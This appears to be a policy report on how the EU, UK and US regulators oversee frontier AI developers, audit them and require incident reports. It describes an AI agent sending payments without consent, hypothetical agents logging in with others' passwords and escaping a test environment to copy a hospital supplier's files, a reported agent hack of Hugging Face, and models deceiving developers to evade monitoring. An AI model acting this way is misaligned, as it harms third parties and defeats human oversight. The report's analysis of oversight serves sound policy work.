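The Bank is trying to bring the two kinds of testing closer together. Breeden wrote in April that it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests and studying frontier agents with the AI Security Institute. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, judged that rigorous testing by specialists such as the institute was important for the safe use of AI. The financial regulators can compel a bank to cooperate but need the institute's expertise. The institute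 has no right to inspect companies, but it could learn from the regulators how agents behave inside them.

### How the EU oversees a bank's suppliers

About a fifth of significant technology incidents at banks between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 began with outside suppliers, according to ECB data reported by Portfolio.hu. There is no suggestion that AI caused these incidents, but they show why supervisors want to examine suppliers as well as banks. Large cloud companies often have better security than their customers, but a failure at one of them can affect many banks at the same time.

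Suppose 40 European banks run their payment agents on the same developer's model. DORA would bring that developer under direct oversight in several steps.

The banks first report the contract in their registers of technology suppliers. The three European supervisory authorities then consider how much damage a failure would do, how important the developer's customers are, whether those customers depend on the developer for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. If the authorities provisionally decide that the developer is critical, it has six weeks to respond.

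Once a supplier is designated, one of the three authorities becomes its lead overseer and can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises. Each designated supplier pays a fee based on its turnover, and the fees together must cover the cost of oversight. Designation therefore extends levy funding to technology companies that would otherwise pay nothing towards financial supervision.

A supplier that refuses to provide information or blocks an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A developer with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could pay up to €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. Cooperating would be cheaper, but a company that badly wanted to protect a secret could afford the penalty.

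The overseer has a right to inspect the supplier, but it can only recommend changes, and the supplier can decline to follow them if it explains why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors would hesitate to do this if 40 banks depended on the model for their payments, because it would hurt the banks as much as the developer.

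By July 2026 the authorities had designated 19 critical suppliers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026). The November 2025 list consisted mainly of cloud, data-centre, telecommunications, financial data and IT-services companies.

### The UK list reaches nine

The UK created its own regime for critical third parties in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the detailed rules came into force on 1 January 2025. Ministers play a larger part than in the EU, because the Treasury designates each company by regulation. The regulators can recommend candidates, and they jointly oversee the designated companies.

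| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the supplier | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury | Federal bank regulators decide which services to examine |
| Number designated | 19 by July 2026 | Nine by November 2026 | The law does not require designation |
| Who oversees it | One of the three authorities leads | Bank of England, PRA and FCA together | The regulators of the banks it serves |
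| Main pressure on a supplier | Daily penalties; banks may have to stop using it | Public censure; limits or a ban on serving financial firms | Examination findings, and pressure through the banks |

The Treasury designated the first four companies from 13 July 2026, choosing the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. It added five more on 17 November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock and Bloomberg provide investment technology and data, and the other three, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, handle payments or other financial processing. The law does not cap the number of designations, but the government expects it to stay small.

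A designated company must test its resilience, assess itself regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). The regulators can gather information and write rules for particular suppliers. They oversee only the company's systemic services to finance, so supervising Amazon's cloud services, for example, would not allow them to inspect its retail business. Banks remain responsible for choosing and checking their suppliers.

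US regulators have examined bank suppliers for much longer. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, when a bank has another company perform certain services for it, federal regulators can examine that work as if the bank were doing it itself. They do not have to designate the supplier first. The Act was written with record-keeping and data processing in mind, and it is less clear how far an examiner could go with a developer whose general-purpose model reaches the bank through a cloud company. The examiner might be able to check how the service handles the bank's data but have a harder time demanding the developer's records of how it trained the model. (New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI within its financial regulator, under a separate state law.)

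### Has anyone designated an AI developer?

No company on the UK's list of designated companies is mainly a developer of frontier models. The list includes companies in the Google, Microsoft and Amazon groups, which all develop AI models, but the UK designated them because they provide cloud services.

Designating a cloud provider addresses only part of the risk. If the bank's payment agent runs on an Anthropic model rented through Amazon, regulators can ask Amazon how quickly it would restore the service after a failure, but they have no equivalent right to ask Anthropic why the model reuses old approvals.

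Designating Anthropic would close some of that gap. Breeden confirmed that the UK could designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. The model was running without interruption on the evening of the 300 payments, but a supervisor could argue that it failed by sending money without consent. That argument would be easier to win if the same thing had happened at many banks.

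The Bank of England accepts that the regime "would only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". Open-weight models are one likely reason. A bank that runs one on its own machines may have no continuing supplier for the Treasury to designate, so managing the risks would depend on the bank's own controls.

The regulators also need better information on which firms use which models. From 18 March 2027, firms will report their important suppliers to the Bank, the PRA and the FCA under a common set of rules. If the reports show that most large banks rely on the same two or three developers, the case for designating those developers will be much stronger. But the reports could miss that dependence if banks name only the cloud companies through which they rent the models.

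### "Wait and see"

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of not doing enough about AI. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee urged regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and markets to harm. Besides the FCA guidance, the MPs wanted AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

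All three bodies rejected the charge in replies that the Committee published in April. They argued that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). The Bank listed years of work, including the model-risk principles, meetings with firms, a regular survey and a consortium of public and private experts. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to its 2024 statement on how its rules apply to AI and to a "Supercharged Sandbox" where firms can experiment with AI. The FCA also expects evidence from the Mills Review, which is looking at how AI will change retail finance into the 2030s.

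The list shows that the Bank was paying attention, but it is a weaker answer to the Committee's complaint about inaction, because most of the items are ways of learning about AI and few require a bank to change anything. The Bank's better defence is its evidence that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system. A detailed rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might also have fitted today's agents badly.

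Breeden agreed with the MPs that stress tests are valuable and described two projects. In one, the Bank examines how different paths for AI investment and adoption could affect the economy. In the other, it simulates markets in which AI agents trade, to see when the agents start to copy one another. Neither is quite what the MPs asked for, because they wanted to prepare individual firms for shocks, and a simulation at the Bank would not show whether a particular lender could cope.

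The Committee has had more success with suppliers. The Treasury had designated none when the MPs complained, but has since designated nine. The MPs welcomed the first four but warned that the government might need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Their recommendation covered both AI and cloud providers, so the Treasury has carried out about half of it so far.

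The Bank's position has also changed. In April it was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review. By the end of June, Breeden had signalled a need for regulation designed for AI, for the first time according to Cyprus Mail.

### The Bank of England's November warning

The Financial Policy Committee met on 19 November 2026, and the Bank published its conclusions a week later. The Committee found that frontier AI was making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It based this finding on the growing abilities of agents and open-weight models, and on recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling agents.

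Part of the warning is that open-weight models could let more people find and exploit weaknesses in software that many banks share, because these models are cheap to run and their safeguards are easier to remove. The same abilities can help defenders, and in July the Bank was not sure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Banks have to test each security update before installing it, since a faulty one can stop payments as effectively as an attack. AI will probably make security updates more frequent.

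A second part concerns agents that do not act as their users and developers intend, like the one in the payment case. The Committee wants firms to limit what agents can access, and to test and monitor whether they stay within their instructions "rather than assuming such alignment". The AI institutes recommend something similar but, unlike them, a PRA supervisor can ask a bank for proof that it has done so.

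The third part would remain even if every agent worked perfectly. Suppose a million savers tell their agents to keep their money in the safest account that pays a decent rate, and a rumour about one bank spreads online. The agents, many of them running on the same model, read the same posts and move the savings within minutes. Each agent has followed its instructions, but together they have started a bank run, a risk that tests of a single agent would not reveal.

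In Project Logos, the Bank is studying a related problem with the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. According to Business Quarter, the project puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Such experiments can show how a panic might begin, but their results depend on how realistic the market is and which models the researchers choose.

Consumers' own agents raise the legal question of whether a customer consented to a payment. When the bank's agent sends money without approval, the customer has not consented and the bank pays. But a customer who has given an outside company's agent broad permission to pay bills may have consented to a payment that he or she would never have chosen. The Committee wants answers "rapidly" on who is accountable, who is liable and how consumers get redress. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access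 to customer accounts, which protects customers but also lets banks decide which agents their customers can use.

The Committee said that use of agents in the most important parts of the financial system "continued to appear limited", much as it had said in the spring, and it did not claim that a crisis is close. The survey gives some support to the finding of limited use, since only 2 percent of firms reported broad autonomy. But a few firms can matter a great deal if they are large, and the Committee expects the risks to grow, perhaps quickly.

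The warning also doesn't impose a duty on anyone. The nearest thing to a new rule is a joint consultation on managing cyber risk, which the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published on the day of the meeting. Its proposed expectations for regulated firms focus on principles and outcomes, so a bank would still have to work out what they mean for an agent. Since July, the Bank has also run a forum in which the most important UK firms share what they learn about frontier AI with the regulators, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre.

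When presenting the report, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for more international cooperation, especially with China, to test new AI models before and after their release, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. "AI does not stop at the borders," he said. His regulators can require a British bank to explain how it uses a model, but they need the developer's agreement to have anyone test that model before its release.

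## Who audits AI developers, and who pays the auditor?

In the United States, private firms will audit AI developers, and in most cases the developer will choose and pay the firm. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California has passed two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. New York does not require audits either, but it is opening an office funded by developers. In September 2026, six technology companies promised outside audits in a non-binding accord with the White House.

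| Scheme | Who it covers | Public body | Source of money | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General | Fee from developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | Auditors of AI systems | Government Operations Agency | Auditors' registration fees for AB 1405; no appropriation in SB 813 | Loss of registration or designation |
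| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Levy on developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None with legal power over the audits | None reported | None |

Illinois and New York use the same threshold. A company must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, with its affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. A company with an equally powerful model but revenue of $400 million would not need an audit. None of the state bodies appears to have published a staffing figure or budget for this work.

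### What an audit needs

Suppose a large developer trained the model inside the invoice agent. In its safety policy, the developer promises to test whether each new model logs in with other people's passwords, and to delay the release if this happens in more than 5 percent of runs. Checking that promise takes six things:

- a standard to compare the company with, here the 5 percent limit
- an auditor who can tell a thorough test from a superficial one
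- access to the test records, and perhaps to the model
- protection for secrets, because the records could help a competitor or a hacker
- a report of the findings
- a consequence if the company broke its promise

### An audit under the Illinois law

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The House had passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records.

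The developer largely sets the standard it is audited against. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. The auditor checks whether the company has met these duties, but the Act does not set the 5 percent limit or any other, so a developer that promised to delay a release only above 50 percent could pass as easily as one that chose 5 percent.

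Auditors may have little to examine at first, because the duty to have a framework and the audit duty both start on 1 January 2028. Developers that already publish a framework under California law will have a record to show them.

Each developer chooses its own auditor, and the audit provisions do not require state approval of the choice. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

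The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The audit provisions do not expressly mention access to the model, so an auditor who wants to repeat the password test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material. The developer can protect its secrets by making the auditor read documents on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking.

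In the report, the auditor states whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses its internal controls and discloses conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself but must describe and justify them. State officials can request the report, but with the same redactions, so they may never see why a model failed the password test. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests. Legislators therefore seem to have expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, but the audit provisions give officials no clear right to them.

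A bad audit does not by itself stop a release. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026), a technology supplier's summary, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and says only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU's AI Office could fine a company of that size up to €15 million. Publication may hurt a developer more than the penalty if the developer's redactions leave enough of the auditor's criticism readable.

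### California regulates auditors, not developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

To register, an auditor names the standards it uses, describes its services in no more than 500 words and pays an annual fee. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's skill, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Registration is therefore closer to a listing in a business directory with rules of conduct than to a licence.

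The rules of conduct are still useful. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and describe in their reports anything within the audit's scope that they could not assess. Anyone can report misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, the agency must write the criteria for awarding it to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organization over problems such as conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses.

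*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework", but the law leaves developers free to ignore these organizations. CIO Dive notes that businesses could seek independent testing before the law. The main new incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

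An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more. If a model was certified when it injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but injured people could have lost their cases because a certifier was too lenient.

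Legislators also dropped a planned commission that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced ones for safety. Under the final law, the agency must consider standards that others have already published. It must do this work without a dedicated appropriation. Registration fees under AB 1405 cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the registry, and the agency can spend them only after the Legislature appropriates the money.

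### New York's levy and the White House accord

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office that reports to the state's financial regulator. Large developers must file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Mondaq reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The office will receive developers' disclosures, incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It will not automatically receive audit reports, because the law does not require audits. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not set a minimum level of outside assessment.

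New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. In the password case, this would apply if the developer released the model despite a test result above its 5 percent limit. But without an auditor responsible for checking, the Attorney General would have to learn about the result some other way, perhaps from an employee.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported; a company that withheld a bad audit report would face criticism but no fine.

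### When the developer picks the auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year, a third of its income, from the developer of the password-using model. Its staff find that the developer tested the model on easy tasks, so the reported rate of 4 percent is probably too low. If the firm reports this, the developer may hire someone else next year. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but the ban would not stop this developer from paying the full fee and then not renewing the contract.

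The conflict is worse in AI than in ordinary accounting because AI auditors have so few potential clients. An accounting firm that loses one manufacturer can look for another among thousands, but only a handful of companies may meet the Illinois threshold.

Staff have a similar problem if they hope to work for the developer. California's AB 1405 forbids people to seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. Earlier versions would also have banned them from taking one within 12 months of finishing the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can apply to the developer right after giving it a favourable report.

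The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that AI safety claims depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is a fair description of the market for paid audits, but it overstates the overall problem, since government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models. Four remedies are under discussion or already in use.

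| Remedy | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry, as in California | Developer | Developer | The auditor still depends on the client for its next contract |
| Levy, as in New York | Depends on the law | All large developers | New York's levy funds an office, not audits |
| Assignment by a public body | Public body | Usually the developer | Officials may choose badly or under political pressure |
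| Federation's clearinghouse | Clearinghouse | Developers that join | A developer can stay out |

Having a public body assign auditors addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because the auditor no longer has to please the developer to get more work. British financial regulators can already appoint a reviewer whom the bank has to pay, and the European Commission will assign testing bodies to some high-risk AI systems. Having the public body pay auditors from a levy would go further, because no developer would then pay its own auditor directly. New York could build such a system on its existing levy, but legislators would first have to require audits.

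The Federation's clearinghouse would combine several of these remedies. A federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers that opted in and assign an auditor to each audit. The Federation compares this with the auditing of public companies, whose auditors must be accredited by an independent board that the government oversees.

The paper proposes that private firms do the audits, partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. That argument also weakens the proposal, because a President who can put pressure on an agency that tests models can also put pressure on one that decides who tests them. The White House's informal direction of the government's own testing centre makes this a practical concern. Because the fee is voluntary, a developer that expected a bad result could also decline to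 pay it and keep choosing its own auditor.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

The cost of a frontier audit is hard to estimate before anyone has completed one under the Illinois law. The revenue threshold protects small companies, but large ones could face a separate audit in each state that passes a similar law. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law whose audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own, but this provision does not cover other states' laws. California's SB 813 directs the agency to reuse existing audits where practicable. If more states write their own rules, developers will have a stronger case for a single national standard.

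Secrecy is a more difficult objection because both sides have a point. Someone could use a record of how a model broke into a server to do the same, and an auditor who works for several developers could pass ideas from one to another. But an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding months later, and letting the developer redact the report makes this problem worse. One solution would be to give the full report to a few officials with security training and publish a shorter version.

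The shortage of experts affects every scheme. People who know how to test a frontier model have often worked for a frontier developer, which creates another conflict of interest. California's registry bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. This rule is moderate and less wasteful than the approach at CAISI, which lost a director within a week over his past employment at Anthropic.

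Accounting firms may fill part of the gap. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's existing rules on independence and reporting instead of some of the new ones. Accountants know how to check whether a company followed a procedure and kept proper records, but they would probably need outside engineers to judge whether the password test was any good.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued at a hearing in July 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because audit standards were lacking, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary. The final law partly reflects this objection, since it requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Waiting for complete standards also has a drawback, because auditors usually learn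 what a standard should contain by doing audits. Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare, a year before California's registry has to open.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit can miss most of what a developer does, since a company may release several models between audits. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more continuous check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

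In the password case, an embedded evaluator could watch the test as it happened and ask why the developer had chosen such easy tasks, while an auditor who arrived a year later would have only the records. But the evaluator would need the company's permission to be there. Unless a contract protected the evaluator's access and right to publish, the company could keep them out of a difficult meeting or end the arrangement after a critical finding. Working alongside the same engineers every day might also make an evaluator slower to criticise them.

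It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, who pays them, which models they can examine and whether they can publish without approval.

### Does anyone have to test how an agent behaves?

None of these state laws requires an auditor to run an agent and see what it does. In Illinois, if a company's framework commits it to a password test, the auditor can check that the company ran the test and stayed within the limit, but the auditor may have nothing to check on passwords if the framework does not mention them.

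The frameworks also concern catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One copied invoice falls far below that threshold, but the definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control. A sensible developer would look for early signs of both, such as an agent logging in to other companies' servers, but the Act leaves that decision to the developer.

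California's verification organizations come closer to testing how AI systems behave, because the agency must consider how well they assess the risks of systems in operation. But developers do not have to hire them. The White House accord also seems to cover system behaviour, since Hindustan Times reports that auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which they could hardly do by reading company policies. However, a company that offered auditors only its policies to review would break no law.

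Rep. Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, in November. In an earlier, wider draft, CAISI would have certified organizations to audit whether developers complied with transparency rules, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Auditors would have a harder judgment to make under the later bill, which would require every "very large" developer to retain a licensed organization to assess continuously whether its safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

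A developer with a 50 percent limit could therefore fail even if it had kept its promise. The assessor would probably need evidence of how the model behaves, though it might rely on the developer's tests instead of running new ones. The developer would still hire the assessor, but the Commerce Department could revoke the assessor's licence. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would also report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies.

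## Who must be told when an AI agent causes an incident?

When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the company is more likely than the agent's developer to have a duty to report it. Most reporting laws protect services such as hospitals, banks and power grids, so the duty falls on the organisations that run them. The EU and California also have reporting laws for AI developers, but these mainly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

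### The duties and their deadlines

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Providers of the most advanced models, to the AI Office | Death, serious harm to health, property or rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | Yes; the code's deadlines are for companies that signed it |
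| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | The same harms as in the Act | 2 to 15 days | Not in practice, because the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Operators in critical sectors, to a national response team or authority | Actual or possible severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Yes, through national laws |
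| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, to a national response team and ENISA | A flaw that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | Yes, since 11 September 2026 |
| DORA | Financial firms, to their supervisor | A "major" technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; two later reports | Yes, since January 2025 |
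| CIRCIA | Operators in 16 US sectors, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | No |
| US bank notification rule | Banks, to their federal regulator | Actual or likely material disruption of banking | 36 hours after the bank decides the rule applies | Yes |
| SEC disclosure rule | Listed companies, to the public | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding it is material | Yes |
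| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Safety incidents much like California's | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Developers can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta declined.

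The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
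- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Without that exclusion, a developer could avoid reports by running fewer such tests. Every frontier developer must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, up to $1 million per violation.

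### Why CIRCIA has not started

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 but left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents they must report. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and received hundreds of comments. It held public meetings in June 2026, missed its September target for the final rule and sent the text to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

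Such a review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026), so this one could last until 30 December. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (National Law Review, 2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Companies do not have to report anything under CIRCIA until the rule takes effect.

The final text of the CIRCIA rule is not public and may be narrower than the proposal, which would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Under the proposal, an incident counts if something endangers data or a computer system "without lawful authority" and the effects are substantial. That wording does not require a human attacker, so it could cover an AI agent that logs in without permission. CISA will also be able to subpoena companies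 for information, according to Poireault's *US* (2026).

### An agent copies a hospital supplier's files

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased model as an agent. The agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of an EU company that makes infusion pumps. The company keeps repair records for the hospitals that buy its pumps, and some of the records include patients' names.

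- **Monday 7 December, 02:00:** The agent logs in with a password it found online and copies 4,000 files. All the supplier's systems keep running.
- **Monday, 09:00:** The developer's staff notice the login in the agent's log.
- **Tuesday, 10:00:** The developer phones the supplier and describes the files.
- **Tuesday, 15:00:** The supplier tells the hospitals.

None of the rules in the table required the developer to make that phone call. If the developer had said nothing, the supplier might never have noticed the login, and neither the supplier's deadlines nor the hospitals' would have started.

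| Rule | Who might have to report | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Supplier | If the incident is significant, a warning by Wednesday 10:00, a notification by Friday 10:00 and a final report within another month |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Hospitals | A report to the data protection authority by Friday 15:00, unless the patients are unlikely to be at risk |
| AI Act and code of practice | Developer | Possibly a report by Saturday 12 December, if the rules cover an unreleased model |
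| Cyber Resilience Act | Supplier | No duty, because other laws cover medical devices |
| DORA | Nobody | No duty, because no financial firm was involved |
| California SB 53 | Developer | No duty unless the agent deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk; if it did, a report by 22 December |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No duty until 1 January |

The supplier has to decide whether the incident is significant under NIS2. There was no outage, so that depends on whether the copied files could cause considerable damage to the company or to others. Patient records might, but a price list probably would not. The GDPR is clearer, because it covers accidental as well as deliberate breaches of personal data.

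If the supplier were in Ohio, NIS2 would not apply. Reporting to CISA is voluntary for now, but under the proposed CIRCIA rule the supplier would have until Friday 10:00 to report a substantial loss of confidentiality. If it held the patient records on the hospitals' behalf, US health privacy law would give it up to 60 days to tell them. If its shares were publicly traded and it decided on Wednesday that the incident was material, the SEC rule would require it to disclose the incident by Tuesday 15 December. That rule would probably not apply to the developer, even if the developer were a listed company, because the agent harmed someone else's network.

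The lack of an attacker would matter more if the agent had got in through a flaw in the supplier's remote-access software. The maker of that software has to report a flaw if a "malicious actor" has exploited it, and it is doubtful that an agent counts as one if nobody told it to break in. Intent also matters at banks. Under DORA's detailed rules, malicious access to a critical service that may lead to data loss is enough to make an incident "major". If the access was not malicious, the incident has to pass at least two other thresholds, such as cost, duration or the number of customers affected.

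An American bank in the supplier's position would probably not have to notify its regulator under the bank notification rule, because copying files does not disrupt banking. It might still have to do so under separate rules on customer data.

Because no one was injured, most of California's list does not apply. The case for a report under Article 55 of the AI Act is also weaker, although the developer could have harmed the patients' legal rights by obtaining their records.

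### Near misses and incidents in the laboratory

If the supplier's server had rejected the password, none of these deadlines would have started, and only the developer would have known what the agent had tried to do.

Reporting laws written for computer networks reasonably leave out failed logins. A server on the internet may receive thousands a day, and an authority that had to read about all of them would miss the serious attacks. But a failed login by an AI agent can be more informative, because the developer may soon sell the same model to many customers, and the same attempt may succeed against another server.

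In the EU, it is also unclear whether incidents during testing must be reported, because the Commission and some members of the European Parliament disagree about whether the AI Act's safety duties apply before a model is on sale. California avoids this problem because its reporting portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, accepts reports about models that a developer uses only internally. The law also requires a report to state whether internal use was involved. But the incident must still fit one of the four categories, which usually exclude a break-in that injures nobody.

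Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A developer might mention the supplier's case in that summary, but the law does not require the summary to describe each incident.

EU law allows voluntary reports of near misses, which NIS2 defines as events that could have compromised data or services but did not. Any organisation can report one under NIS2, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar provision. However, developers have little reason to report near misses that would embarrass them.

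OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen its law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the supplier's case almost exactly. However, the proposal as Engadget quotes it only requires monitoring, so a developer could detect an incident without telling the state.

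According to Pho, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers would still have had to judge whether a copied set of repair records increased that risk.

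### Britain considers near-miss reports

On 12 October 2026 the UK government said it would examine how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it may do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the wider rules on essential services. It wants to cover risks such as AI systems that evade human oversight, and to help organisations learn from near misses quickly enough to prevent later harm.

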